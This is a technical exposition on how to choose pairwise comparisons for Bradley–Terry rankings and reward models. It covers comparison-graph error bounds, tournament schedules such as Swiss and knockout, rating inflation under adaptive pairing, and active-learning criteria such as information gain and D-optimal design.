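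A good comparison graph can be sparse. An expander is a sparse graph in which every group of up to half the items has many links to the rest, and it matches the complete graph up to a constant factor. Comparing every pair of 100 items once takes 4,950 comparisons, while an expander that gives each item six partners takes 300. Shah and colleagues recommend sparse expanders when samples are small.

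The eigenvalue bound can greatly overstate the error of a particular design because it is calculated as if the design measured every contrast as badly as the worst one. For the ten nearly equal items, λ₂ is about 20 times smaller for the chain than for the complete graph, but the chain's total error is less than four times as large (0.66 against 0.18). Chen criticises eigenvalue bounds for missing the correct error rates and argues for using effective resistance instead. Shah and colleagues themselves conjecture that the true error depends on the sum of the reciprocals of all the nonzero eigenvalues, which is proportional to the average resistance between items.

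These results assume a connected graph chosen in advance, independent answers, enough comparisons, and a known limit B on how far any reward lies from the average. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raising B from 1 to 3 increases the factor that multiplies the upper bound from about 23 to about 41,000. Without a limit, the worst-case error is infinite, because the answers can become too predictable to show how large the gap between two rewards is. The rankings of graphs by n²/N and n³/N are therefore most useful for items of similar quality.

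Shah and colleagues also tested the designs on people. They recruited 140 crowdworkers for each of three tasks: judging the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs and the distances between cities. Each worker saw pairs from one of five graphs. The complete graph did best and the chain worst, broadly as the theory predicts.

In *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019) use resistance to bound the error. They consider k comparisons on every line of the graph and estimate exp(r) for each item instead of the reward r. Ignoring logarithms, their method's relative error is at most proportional to b·√(Ω/k), where Ω is the largest resistance between two items when every line has resistance 1. The factor b is an upper limit on the ratio between the largest and smallest exp(r), so it is 7.4 if rewards span 2 units and 403 if they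 span 6. In the worst case, no method can do better than a bound of the same form with the average resistance in place of Ω and without b.

Both results require k to be large, and the method fails outright if all the answers for some pair agree. The error measure also gives low-reward items little weight. An item six units below the best has an exp(r) about 400 times smaller, so even a serious error about it may barely change the measured error.

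Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, bound the error for each pair of items separately. One term in the bound depends on the resistance between the two items, and the other depends on the second-smallest eigenvalue, which measures how well connected the whole graph is. They too assume that rewards stay within a bounded range. When the resistance term is large enough compared with the other, the estimated gap between the two items is approximately normal, with variance equal to the resistance.

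When the bias isn't negligible, the resistance can make an estimate look more trustworthy than it is. Han and colleagues work out a case in which annotators compare two central items with each of 2,046 others, 50 times per pair, but never compare the two central items directly. Their formula gives the estimated gap between the central items a standard deviation of 0.009 and a bias of 0.015. Averaging over many routes reduces the random error, but each route passes through a poorly measured item and contributes a small bias in the same direction.

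Indirect comparison can still work well on an uneven network. Han and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model to simulate new results for 124,005 matches played among 1,076 professional tennis players. They checked nine pairs of players, including four pairs who had never met. The 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true gap in ability in 93.6 to 96.4 per cent of simulations.

But the simulated players followed the model exactly, and real preferences may not. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same language model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The paper attributes this to people judging near-copies on the few details that differ. Comparing two versions only through their votes against other models would therefore understate how strongly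 people prefer one to the other, and collecting more of those votes would not correct this.

### Two groups with a weak link

Weak links are a problem even when the model is right. Suppose the ten nearly equal items form two groups of five. The designer spends 880 of the 900 comparisons evenly on the pairs within the groups and the other 20 on a single pair that links them. The variance of the estimated difference between two items in the same group is 0.036. For two items in different groups, neither of them in the linking pair, it is 0.036 + 0.2 + 0.036, or 0.27.

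The 0.2 comes from the link. Doubling the comparisons within the groups lowers the total only to 0.24, and no number of them can bring it below 0.2. In electrical terms, knowing each group perfectly would shrink that group to a single point, but the current would still have to cross the link.

Moving 80 comparisons from within the groups to the link between them reduces the variance to 0.12. Spreading the resulting 100 cross-group comparisons over five separate pairs reduces it to 0.07, because the groups are no longer connected through only one item on each side. Accuracy within the groups barely falls.

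The link between two groups is even weaker if one group is much better than the other. If the gap is 4 units, 20 comparisons between a good reply and a bad one estimate it with a variance of at least 2.8, or a standard error of about 1.7. Comparing both groups with items of intermediate quality, if any exist, could give a more accurate estimate.

### When items share a model

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out that N replies often come with only N/2 comparisons, with each reply appearing once. The comparison graph then consists of isolated pairs, so a reward model for language would be impossible to train if every reply needed a separate reward. Chatbot Arena, by contrast, had about 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models.

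Reward models avoid this problem by computing the reward from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and reply. Two comparisons with no reply in common can then inform the same parameters. For example, if annotators prefer the reply with a caveat for both a medical question and a question about electrical repairs, both choices are evidence about how much caveats are worth. Sun and colleagues see no inherent reason to compare only replies to the same prompt, since the model can score any prompt-reply pair.

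With a shared model, the comparison graph no longer needs to be connected, but the compared pairs must still differ in every respect the model has to learn about. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, one of which records whether a reply contains dangerous instructions. If every comparison is between two dangerous replies or two harmless ones, that feature cancels and its weight remains unknown. If 20 of 900 comparisons pair a dangerous reply with a harmless one, the variance of the weight is at least 0.2, the same lower bound as for the weak link between groups. The 20 comparisons can come from any prompts, as long as the embedding represents danger the same way across them.

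## Tournament schedules as ways to choose pairs

A tournament schedule determines which items are compared and when. The timing matters because annotators have to wait whenever the next pairs depend on earlier answers. The table compares the main schedules for items that each have a separate reward.

| Schedule | Comparisons for n items | With 100 items | Rounds that wait for answers, with 100 items |
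|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | n(n−1)/2 | 4,950 | 0 |
| Knockout | n−1 | 99 | 6 |
| Swiss system, R rounds | nR/2 | 400 if R = 8 | 7 |
| Quicksort | grows as n log n | about 650 on average | usually a dozen or so |
| Merge sort | grows as n log n | 573 at most | 193 at most |

### Round robin

A round robin compares every item with every other item once. Organisers usually arrange the rounds by the circle method. With six replies, A, B and C are placed in one row, with F, E and D opposite them. The first round compares A with F, B with E and C with D. A then stays in place while the other five move one place round the two rows, so the second round compares A with E, F with D and B with C. After five rounds, all 15 pairs have been compared. If the number of items is odd, one place is left empty and the item opposite it is not compared in that round.

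In a round robin, the designer knows every pair in advance, so nobody has to wait for earlier results. It spreads comparisons evenly across pairs, which is D-optimal when rewards are equal, and it can expose cycles of preference because it includes every pair. Scoring is simple because ranking the items by number of wins gives the same order as fitting the Bradley–Terry model. However, 100 replies require 4,950 comparisons, and if the replies differ greatly in quality, many of the answers would be almost certain beforehand.

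A designer who can't make every comparison can run only some of the rounds. Any two consecutive rounds of the circle method already join all the items in a single ring. But consecutive rounds give each item opponents from one stretch of the table, which leaves the network poorly connected for its size. A designer who can run only ten of the 99 rounds should therefore pick them at random.

### Knockout

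In a knockout, the loser of each comparison drops out and the winner goes on to the next round. Every comparison removes one item, so finding a winner among n items takes n−1 comparisons.

A knockout tournament needs very few comparisons, but its result is unreliable. If the best of eight replies has an 80 per cent chance of winning each comparison, it wins all three rounds only 51 per cent of the time. Even when annotators never make mistakes, the second-best reply is eliminated before the final if it starts in the same half of the draw as the best, which happens three times in seven. Four of the eight replies are compared only once.

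Repeating the knockout with new draws doesn't solve the problem. Webb and Picinali (2025), in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, simulated listening tests with 8, 16 and 32 sounds of known quality and randomly flipped between 10 and 40 per cent of the judgements. They restarted the knockout until the budget ran out, then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to all the answers. The results were no better than those from random pairs, and sometimes worse.

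### Swiss system

The Swiss system, which comes from chess, eliminates no items. The first round pairs items at random. Each later round pairs items with the same number of wins, or as close as possible, and usually avoids repeating a pair. Webb and Picinali's version runs for about log₂ n + 2 rounds, or eight rounds for 100 items.

Suppose 16 replies are compared in a four-round Swiss tournament and annotators never make mistakes. One reply finishes with four wins, four with three, six with two, four with one, and one with none. The best and worst replies stand out, but the six in the middle have the same record. In Webb and Picinali's simulations, the Swiss system estimated quality well when there were at least 16 sounds.

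Official chess tournaments use long, complex pairing rules meant to treat players fairly as well as rank them correctly. Sauer, Cseh and Lenzner (2024) dispute the official method and propose alternatives in *Improving ranking quality and fairness in Swiss-system chess tournaments*. Fairness to the items being ranked doesn't matter when comparing replies, so the basic rule is enough.

Several research groups now use Swiss tournaments with a language model as the judge. In *PSYCHEPASS*, Chen, Wan and colleagues (2026) ranked 12 language models on their skill as counsellors. Four rounds took 24 pairings instead of the 66 in a round robin, and the researchers describe the rankings from the two formats as highly consistent. They also trained a reward model on the tournament's results, and a language model trained with it beat its original version by 62 wins to 25. This shows that results from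 a Swiss tournament can train a useful reward model, but not that they work better than results from random pairs.

A Swiss tournament saves more comparisons over a round robin as the number of items grows. For each of 1,000 mathematics problems, *SABER-MATH* (Georgiev, Drencheva et al., 2026) ranked 150 other problems by relevance. Each ranking took 1,500 comparisons over twenty Swiss rounds, while a round robin would have taken 11,175.

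Many Swiss tournaments keep a running score called an Elo rating, which rises after a win and falls after a loss, and changes more when the result was unexpected. Because Elo ratings depend on the order of the matches, *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) uses a provisional score only to choose pairs, and fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the results at the end. The paper ranks nine language models by their jokes and reports that the ranking changed little with fewer comparisons. With two rounds, each prompt needs about nine comparisons instead of 36.

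### Sorting

A sorting algorithm can also choose the pairs, using an annotator's answer to decide each comparison. Quicksort picks one reply at random, compares all the others with it, and splits them into a better group and a worse group. It then does the same within each group. Annotators can label all the comparisons with the chosen reply at the same time, so sorting 100 replies usually takes only about a dozen rounds.

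Merge sort sorts small groups, then merges them by repeatedly comparing the best remaining reply in one group with the best remaining in another. It uses fewer comparisons than quicksort, but the comparisons within a merge must be made one after another. No method can guarantee to sort 100 items with fewer than 525 comparisons, because there are about 2⁵²⁵ possible orders and, in the worst case, each answer rules out at most half of those that remain.

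Any correct sort must compare every pair of neighbours in the final order, because no other comparisons can determine which of the two is higher. A sort therefore includes the chain of neighbouring pairs that is D-optimal for widely spaced rewards. But it makes each comparison once and skips any whose result follows from earlier answers. The answers always fit the final order, so they give almost no information about how large the gaps between rewards are.

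Mistakes are also hard to undo, because a reply that wrongly loses to quicksort's chosen reply stays in the worse group for the rest of the sort. Repeating the sort with different chosen replies can reveal such mistakes. But Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, tried repeated quicksort on simulated items and left it out of their main results because it did much worse than the other methods they tested.

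### Choosing a whole round by its expected information

The Swiss system pairs items with similar records because their comparisons are hard to predict. Glickman and Jensen instead calculate how much each comparison should teach. The designer starts with a probability distribution over the rewards and updates it after every round. For each possible pair, the rule works out how far the answer should move that distribution on average, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For a comparison with two possible answers, this comes to

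expected gain = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

where p is the chance that the first item wins, the averages run over the rewards that are still plausible, and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) measures how unpredictable the answer is.

If the designer already knows that two replies have equal rewards, each has a one-half chance of winning, and the expected information gain from comparing them is zero. If the gap is equally likely to be 2 or −2, the average chance of winning is also one half, but the expected gain is 0.47 bits. A rule that computed p(1−p) from the average chance of winning would score both pairs the same.

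The rule also chooses all the pairs in a round together. Suppose the expected gain is 0.30 bits for A–B, 0.25 for A–C, 0.25 for B–D and 0.05 for every other pair. Choosing A–B first leaves C–D, for a total of 0.35 bits, while choosing A–C and B–D gives 0.50 bits. Glickman and Jensen find the best combination with an optimisation method from graph theory.

Such calculations depend on a correct model of the annotators. Webb and Picinali tested a later method that also chooses pairs by expected information gain, and it generally gave the most accurate scores. But when answers were very noisy, simpler schedules such as the Swiss system could do better. The researchers attribute this to misleading predictions of information gain. In each round, their own method, Sort-MST, pairs items with similar Elo ratings, choosing the pairs so that together they connect all the items. It gave the most accurate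 rankings.

### A simulated test for AI feedback

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos compared several schedules as ways to collect human feedback for AI systems. They simulated 100 items with normally distributed true values and allowed ties, which were most likely between similar items. They judged each method by the correlation between its estimates and the true values. The baseline chose pairs at random and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, the usual approach in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

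Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos's own schedule, Swiss InfoGain, begins with random pairs and then favours pairs with a high p(1−p), calculated from the current ratings. Unlike the basic Swiss system, it can pair items whose records differ. It outperformed all the other methods over most of the budget range. Random pairs needed more than 17,500 comparisons to overtake it, and repeated round robins scored by number of wins needed more than 15,000. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos describe these results as gains in data efficiency of about 86 and 83 per cent.

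Those percentages are correct only if Swiss InfoGain used about 2,500 comparisons, which is consistent with the report for the same experiment that it needed fewer than 2,500 on average. For an earlier experiment, however, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos give a budget of around 550 and report that the method beat a full round robin with a ninth of the data. With 2,500 comparisons, it would have used about half the data. The large savings therefore apply to a schedule that uses about 25 comparisons per item, and the method's advantage at 550 comparisons is uncertain. The published algorithm doesn't show which budget is right, because it has no cut-off for discarding uninformative pairs, although Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos say that the method discards them.

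It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the pairing rule. Ranking pairs by p(1−p) gives the same order as ranking them by how close their ratings are. The basic Swiss schedule stopped after about 500 comparisons, when no two items had the same score, so Swiss InfoGain may have beaten it mainly because it asked up to five times as many questions.

The baseline is also unusual because its Bradley–Terry fit, as published, takes only 20 small steps from equal ratings. With little data, it stops well before the maximum-likelihood estimate, and a full fit with a suitable penalty might have done better. Still, in the experiment with about 550 comparisons, the two full Swiss schedules were the only low-budget methods that consistently beat this baseline, while a schedule that switched from random rounds to Swiss pairing did not.

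Correlation also can't show whether a schedule exaggerates the gaps between items, because doubling every rating leaves the correlation unchanged.

### Why pairing by results stretches the ratings

Suppose four replies are equally good, and in the first round A beats B and C beats D by chance. The Swiss system then pairs the winners, A and C, and the losers, B and D. Whatever the second-round results, one reply finishes with two wins, two with one and one with none, and no answer contradicts that order. A fit with a mild penalty that treats rewards as having a standard deviation of 2 gives ratings of about 1.5, 0, 0 and −1.5 or about 1.3, 0.3, −0.3 and −1.3, with equal probability.

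If the second round instead matched winners with losers, the answers would form a cycle a quarter of the time, in which case all four ratings would correctly be zero. The average squared rating would be 0.7, compared with 1.0 under Swiss pairing.

Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, give a similar explanation for larger tournaments. When two strong, closely matched items meet, one has to win, and beating a strong opponent pushes the winner's rating very high. The effect would disappear with enough comparisons, but most assessments have few per item. A given set of answers produces the same ratings however the pairs were chosen, but adaptive pairing distorts the ratings by making answers that produce extreme ratings more likely.

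To measure the distortion, Hamilton and Tawn simulated assessments of 100 items, each with 1,000 comparisons over 20 rounds. No More Marking, a company that runs such assessments for schools, normally requests that many comparisons for 100 pieces of work. The true rewards had a standard deviation of 2 and followed a normal, two-peaked or skewed distribution. For each distribution, they ran 1,000 assessments with random pairs and 1,000 with Swiss pairs.

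They fitted the Bradley–Terry model with four different corrections for bias. The most common one in this field, the ε-adjustment, moves each item's number of wins slightly towards half its number of comparisons. A second method gives every item a quarter of a win and a quarter of a loss against an imaginary average item. A third, devised by David Firth, favours ratings for which the information matrix has a large determinant. The last, the α-adjustment, adds a small fraction of a win in each direction to every pair, including pairs that were never compared.

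With random pairs, all four corrections kept the bias small. With Swiss pairs, estimates were too high for strong items and too low for weak items under every correction, but the α-adjustment reduced this bias far more than the others. It was also the only one that recovered the true standard deviation.

Even an excellent item wins only about half its comparisons when it keeps meeting other excellent items. The ε-adjustment depends on the share of comparisons an item wins, so it hardly changes such an item's rating. By contrast, the α-adjustment depends on the item's predicted chance against every other item, so it pulls back an extreme rating whichever items it met.

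Hamilton and Tawn then removed most of the remaining bias with a bootstrap, which estimates an error by repeating the whole procedure on simulated data. They treated the estimated ratings as true, simulated 40 new tournaments from them, and measured the average change in each item's rating. If an item's rating was 3.0 and the simulated tournaments gave it 3.6 on average, the estimated bias would be 0.6 and the corrected rating 2.4. Each simulated Swiss tournament kept the original first round but chose the later pairs afresh. In tests on 100 assessments per condition, this brought the bias close to zero whichever correction they started with.

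The bootstrap requires the exact pairing rule, so developers who pair adaptively should save the code that chose the pairs along with the answers. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model at the end, as Ajayi and Mitra do, makes the ratings independent of the order of the matches but doesn't by itself prevent the bias. Hamilton and Tawn also fitted their ratings to the complete results and still found it.

A stretched reward scale also affects the policy. The best policy's output probabilities depend on the reward divided by β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so doubling every reward gap has the same effect as halving β.

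### Inflated reliability in school assessment

Education researchers discovered this problem when they began to use comparisons instead of marks. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes an adaptive method that a project at Goldsmiths, University of London, developed between 2004 and 2010. In the project's main trial, 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons of about 350 pupils' design portfolios, which was less than 6 per cent of the possible pairs. After four Swiss rounds, the software chose pairs with an estimated gap of about 0.67, so that the better portfolio would win two times in three.

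The project reported a scale separation reliability of 0.95, which is very high for school examinations. This statistic estimates the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences in quality. The standard deviation of the ratings was 4.45 times their typical standard error, which gives a reliability of 1 − 1/4.45² = 0.95. But if the schedule spreads the ratings out, the formula counts the extra spread as real differences.

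Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, challenged the reported figures by showing in simulations that an adaptive schedule can produce a reliability above 0.8 from purely random answers. A reliability threshold therefore offers little protection when pairs are chosen adaptively. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets from several disciplines. They recommend a reliability threshold of 0.8 and found that ten comparisons per item are generally enough.

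A safer check is to have two separate groups judge the same work. Kimbell reports that when two groups of judges ranked the same International Baccalaureate essays, the reliability statistic was 0.95 but the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.64. In two studies of mathematics assessment with the same software, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87, close to the reported reliability of about 0.9. So the inflation depends on the circumstances, and the statistic alone isn't enough to tell when it is serious.

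In 2018 the software's developers proposed making the schedule less adaptive. They recommended a gap of at least 1.5 between the paired items, with a minimum of 15 rounds, or a gap of 2.5 with a minimum of 12. Comparing items 1.5 apart gives only 60 per cent as much information as comparing evenly matched items, so the wider gap loses some of the efficiency that adaptive pairing was supposed to provide. Bramley considered the gap of 1.5 sensible but still asked whether adaptive pairing was worthwhile, since random pairs give a secure result with somewhat more judging.

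Real essays show how large the distortion can be. In 2019 Bramley and Sylvia Vitello published a study in which examiners compared 150 English essays under an adaptive schedule and a different group compared them under a random one. Each essay had about 14 comparisons under the adaptive schedule and 13 under the random one. Hamilton and Tawn reanalysed the results and found these standard deviations for the estimated rewards:

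| Correction | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All data combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | not available | 1.52 |
| Firth's method | 4.02 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| ε-adjustment | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Imaginary average item | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| α-adjustment, α = 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| α-adjustment, α = 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

Every column uses the same essays and corrections, but without a correction, the ratings from the adaptive schedule are spread three times as widely as those from the combined data. The stronger α-adjustment brings the adaptive spread close to that of the combined data but compresses the ratings from the random schedule too much. No single strength suits every schedule, which is a good reason to prefer the bootstrap when the pairing rule is known. Hamilton and Tawn couldn't apply the bootstrap to these essays because the details of the adaptive algorithm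 were no longer available.

None of these studies trained a reward model. A network that shares what it learns across thousands of prompts may exaggerate differences in reward less than a method that rates each item separately. But a developer who pairs replies by their current scores should still check the size of the predicted gaps on randomly chosen pairs, since the ranking can be correct even when the gaps are too large.

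### The bottom of the table

Many tournaments are designed to find a winner and give losers few comparisons. In a knockout with 64 replies, 32 are eliminated after one comparison. A harmful reply will probably be among them if annotators recognise the harm, but so will many harmless replies that lost narrowly or were paired with a strong reply. Each repeat of the knockout adds about one comparison for the worst reply and up to six for the best.

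The Swiss system compares the worst reply as often as the best, but those comparisons may still not show how bad the worst reply is. Suppose two replies have rewards of −3 and −8, and each meets eight opponents with rewards of about 0. The first loses all eight comparisons 68 per cent of the time, and the second almost always does. If both lose all eight, they get the same rating, and the designer's choice of correction determines how low it is.

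Not knowing this is harmless if the aim is to pick the best reply, but it matters for training a policy. If the reply at −8 is dangerous and the reward model scores it at −3, the error multiplies the policy's odds of giving that reply rather than an ordinary one by about 150 when β = 1.

The distortion from Swiss pairing pushes low ratings lower. It doesn't help the policy tell dangerous replies from dull ones, because it lowers the ratings of both.

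An opponent with a reward of −5 would separate the two replies quickly, because it would lose to the first 88 per cent of the time and beat the second 95 per cent. But a designer can arrange these comparisons only if the candidate pool contains a reply that bad.

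## Selecting pairs for a reward model that generalises

A tournament gives each item its own rating, which is no help with an output that nobody has compared. A reward model can score new outputs because it computes the reward from features:

r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is a list of numbers that describes prompt x and output y, and θ contains a weight for each number. The reward gap between outputs A and B is θ · z, where z = φ(x, A) − φ(x, B) is their feature difference.

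Suppose a reward model has two features, one for containing a caveat and one for containing an example, and their weights start out independent, each with mean zero and variance 4. An annotator compares two replies to a medical question that differ only in the caveat. The answer gives 0.25 units of information, which lowers the variance of the caveat weight from 4 to 2. Because the same weight applies to every prompt, the reduction carries over to prompts that nobody has written yet. The variance of the reward gap falls from 8 to 6 for a pair that differs in both features, but stays at 4 for a pair that differs only in the example. The designer therefore has to choose pairs that cover the directions in which outputs can differ.

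In a large network, φ is usually the output of the last hidden layer, which may hold hundreds or thousands of numbers with no clear meaning. The network also learns φ from the answers, so the directions change during training.

### One round of selection

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) describe a typical procedure in *Reviving The Classics*. In each round they draw 500 prompts and take ten outputs for each, which gives 45 pairs per prompt and 22,500 candidate pairs in total. They compute each pair's feature difference with the reward model from the previous round, score the pairs, and choose a batch of 125 to 1,000. Annotators label the batch, though in these experiments an existing reward model took their place. The researchers then add the new labels to the old ones, retrain the whole reward model and start again with fresh prompts.

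Retraining is fast here because the reward model is a small network on top of a language model's fixed embeddings. With 10,000 labels, it takes a few minutes, far less time than people need to label a batch.

Methods differ mainly in how they score pairs. Nearly all need a predicted reward gap and an estimate of its uncertainty, and some of the simplest get both by keeping several reward models.

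### Disagreement, volume removal and information gain

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained on the same answers from different random starting points. Christiano and colleagues used one in 2017 to find pairs on which the models' predictions differed. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) describes the common version, in which each model predicts which output will win and the designer picks the pair with the most evenly split predictions.

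Suppose four models give the following chances that A beats B for three pairs. The last three columns score each pair by the variance of the votes, by volume removal and by information gain.

| Pair | Predicted chance that A wins | Variance of votes | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies | 0.51, 0.51, 0.49, 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.0003 |
| Real dispute | 0.90, 0.90, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
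| One dissenter | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

Counting votes gives the near-copies the same score as the real dispute, although the models hardly disagree about the near-copies. Using the variance of the predicted chances solves this, because the near-copies score 0.0001 and the real dispute scores 0.16. But ensembles also have more basic problems. Training many large networks takes a lot of compute, so ensembles tend to be small, and models trained on the same few answers can share the same mistake. If they all wrongly predict that a dangerous reply will win, measuring their disagreement won't reveal the mistake.

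Volume removal starts from a probability distribution over θ. After an answer, each possible θ keeps a share of its weight equal to the chance it gave to that answer, and loses the rest. The designer picks the pair whose answer should remove the most weight. For two outputs, the expected amount removed is

2p̄(1 − p̄)

where p̄ is the predicted chance that A wins, averaged over θ. The idea is to halve the set of plausible reward functions with each question, as in a guessing game.

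Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove in *Asking Easy Questions* that two identical options maximise this criterion. They give p̄ = 0.5, the best possible value, but the user's answer provides no information. The paper's less extreme example is a robot learning how fast to move, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally plausible. Volume removal has it ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A choice between 3 and 7 would split the range at the same point, and most users could answer it.

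Volume removal has worked in robotics partly by luck. Bıyık and colleagues point out that the software searching for the best pair of movements usually stops at a local optimum, which may be more informative than the useless global one. Scoring every pair in a pool of language-model replies leaves no local optimum to stop at, so any near-copies in the pool will rank at or near the top.

Information gain removes the fault by subtracting the noise in the answer. It is Glickman and Jensen's expected gain, H(p̄) minus the average of H(p), with both averages taken over the weights θ instead of separate ratings. The first term is the designer's uncertainty about the answer and the second is the annotator's, so the best pairs are hard for the designer to predict but easy for the annotator to answer. Identical options score zero, the minimum. In the table, the pair with one dissenter scores about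 a thousand times higher than the near-copies, while volume removal ranks the near-copies higher. Experiments in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) support this, with fewer wrong answers under information gain, especially in the early queries.

Bıyık and colleagues also use the gain to decide when to stop. They subtract a penalty from each question's gain, for example to account for the annotator's time, and end the session when no remaining question's gain exceeds its penalty.

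The weakness of information gain is that the designer has to supply the distribution over θ. The usual calculation draws many values of θ and averages over them, which is easy with a dozen weights but hard with millions. As in tournaments, information gain also needs a correct model of the annotators. If annotators make more mistakes on some kinds of pair than the model predicts, the designer will ask about those pairs too often.

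### D-optimal design on the last layer

For a network with a linear last layer, we can avoid sampling by treating φ as fixed and θ as the only unknown. The theory for a fixed set of items then applies, with the feature difference z in place of x_ij. Let J be the total information from earlier answers, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix so that it has an inverse. J⁻¹ approximates the covariance of θ, and the variance of a pair's predicted gap is

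v = zᵀJ⁻¹z

One more answer adds p(1−p)zzᵀ to J, which multiplies its determinant by 1 + p(1−p)v. The D-optimal next question is therefore the pair with the largest p(1−p)v.

Both factors matter. Suppose two near-copies have a predicted gap of 0 and a variance of 0.1, two moderately different replies have a gap of 1.5 and a variance of 6, and two very different replies have a gap of 5 and a variance of 9. Their scores are 0.03, 0.89 and 0.06. The moderately different pair scores far higher than the others, even though the near-copies have the most unpredictable answer and the very different replies have the most uncertain gap.

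Shen and colleagues argue for moderate gaps with broad coverage. The two outputs in a useful pair should differ a good deal in their features without making the answer obvious. They illustrate how selection methods behave using a made-up reward function on a plane, where each method chose 200 comparisons from 1,000 random points per round. D-optimal design picked widely spread points and often compared many of them with a single anchor. Choosing pairs with p closest to one half gave comparisons much like random ones, and choosing the largest predicted gaps kept matching extreme points with many others. Shen and colleagues prefer D-optimality to A-optimality because it avoids inverting the information matrix, and to G-optimality because it doesn't need a list of outputs whose rewards matter.

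Maximising the determinant of J is also closely linked to information gain. If the distribution over θ is Gaussian, its entropy is half the logarithm of the determinant of its covariance, plus a constant, so maximising the determinant of J minimises the remaining entropy.

In *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025) apply the method to DPO, which has no separate reward model. They assume a log-linear policy, with π(y|x) proportional to exp(θ · φ(x, y)). The predicted gap is then β(θ · z − b), where b is the log ratio of the two outputs' probabilities under the reference policy. Since b doesn't depend on θ, it affects the information only through p, and each answer contributes β²p(1−p)zzᵀ. Before training, the policy equals the reference policy and every predicted gap is zero, so the information from a pair depends only on its feature difference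 z.

Kveton and colleagues prove that with d features and n answers, the largest error in a predicted gap shrinks roughly as d/√n if the pool is varied enough. Doubling the number of features therefore requires four times as many answers to keep the same guarantee. To reduce computation, they score only 256 random candidates at each step and refit the policy only when the number of answers reaches a power of two.

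The weak point is the assumption that features are fixed. Retraining changes φ, so a direction that looked well covered in one round may not be the same direction in the next. J also omits uncertainty in the earlier layers. Shen and colleagues suspect their method works because good embeddings are already close to linear features, and they accept that it depends on a well-trained embedding model. In *ActiveDPO*, Lin et al. (2026) instead derive a criterion for non-linear rewards and compute it using the language model being trained.

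### Choosing a varied batch

People label pairs in batches, and the highest-scoring pairs are often near-copies of one another. Suppose two copies of a pair each have a D-optimal score p(1−p)v of 4, and an unrelated pair has a score of 2. Choosing the two highest-scoring pairs means asking the same question twice, which multiplies the determinant of J by 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. Asking about one copy and the unrelated pair instead multiplies it by 5 × 3 = 15.

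A simple remedy is to build the batch one pair at a time and update J after adding each one, without waiting for answers. This is possible because J depends on the answers only through the estimate of p. Once the first copy is in the batch, the second copy's score drops from s to s/(1+s), or from 4 to 0.8, so the unrelated pair comes next.

Shen and colleagues use a faster approximation. They imagine labelling the whole pool, calculate for each pair how much the determinant would change if that pair counted slightly less, and keep the pairs with the largest effect. This favours pairs that cover unusual directions. If only one pair in the pool covers a direction, its score is 1, and if ten identical pairs cover it, each scores 0.1. But two copies always get equal scores, so the method can still select both. Removing near-duplicates from the pool beforehand would help.

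Whether batch selection accounts for earlier answers also matters. Shen and colleagues test a version that maximises the determinant for the new batch alone and a "past-aware" version that also includes the information already collected. The first can use labels on directions that earlier batches have covered well.

Information gain can also be measured for a whole batch of queries. BatchBALD, a general active learning method, measures how much all the answers in a batch would jointly reveal about the model, so information shared between questions counts only once. It needs a full probability distribution over the model's parameters. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2025) turns the choice of queries into a convex optimisation problem, so any local optimum is also a global one. The paper uses this method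 to fit an image generator to one user's taste.

### Uncertainty relative to the gap

G-optimal design aims to make the worst prediction as good as possible. For reward models, this means minimising the largest variance v of any pair's reward gap. A common shortcut is to ask next about the pair with the largest v. This finds neglected directions but does not account for what the uncertainty is about.

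Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that a wide confidence interval can be harmless. Suppose the model estimates one pair's gap as 3, give or take 2, and another's as 0.4, give or take 1. The intervals are

- first pair: 1 to 5
- second pair: −0.6 to 1.4

The G-optimal shortcut picks the first pair because its interval is twice as wide as the second's. But the first interval lies entirely above zero, so we already know which output annotators prefer. The second interval contains zero, so the preference could go either way.

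Zhao and Jun turn this into a design criterion. Say that the designer wants the model to predict the right winner for every pair. For one pair, it does so whenever the error in the estimated gap is smaller than the true gap. With N comparisons and average information M per comparison, the error is, with high probability, at most

c · √(zᵀM⁻¹z / N)

where c depends on the required confidence and grows only slowly with N. Requiring this to be less than |θ · z| and rearranging gives

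√N > c · √(zᵀM⁻¹z) / |θ · z|

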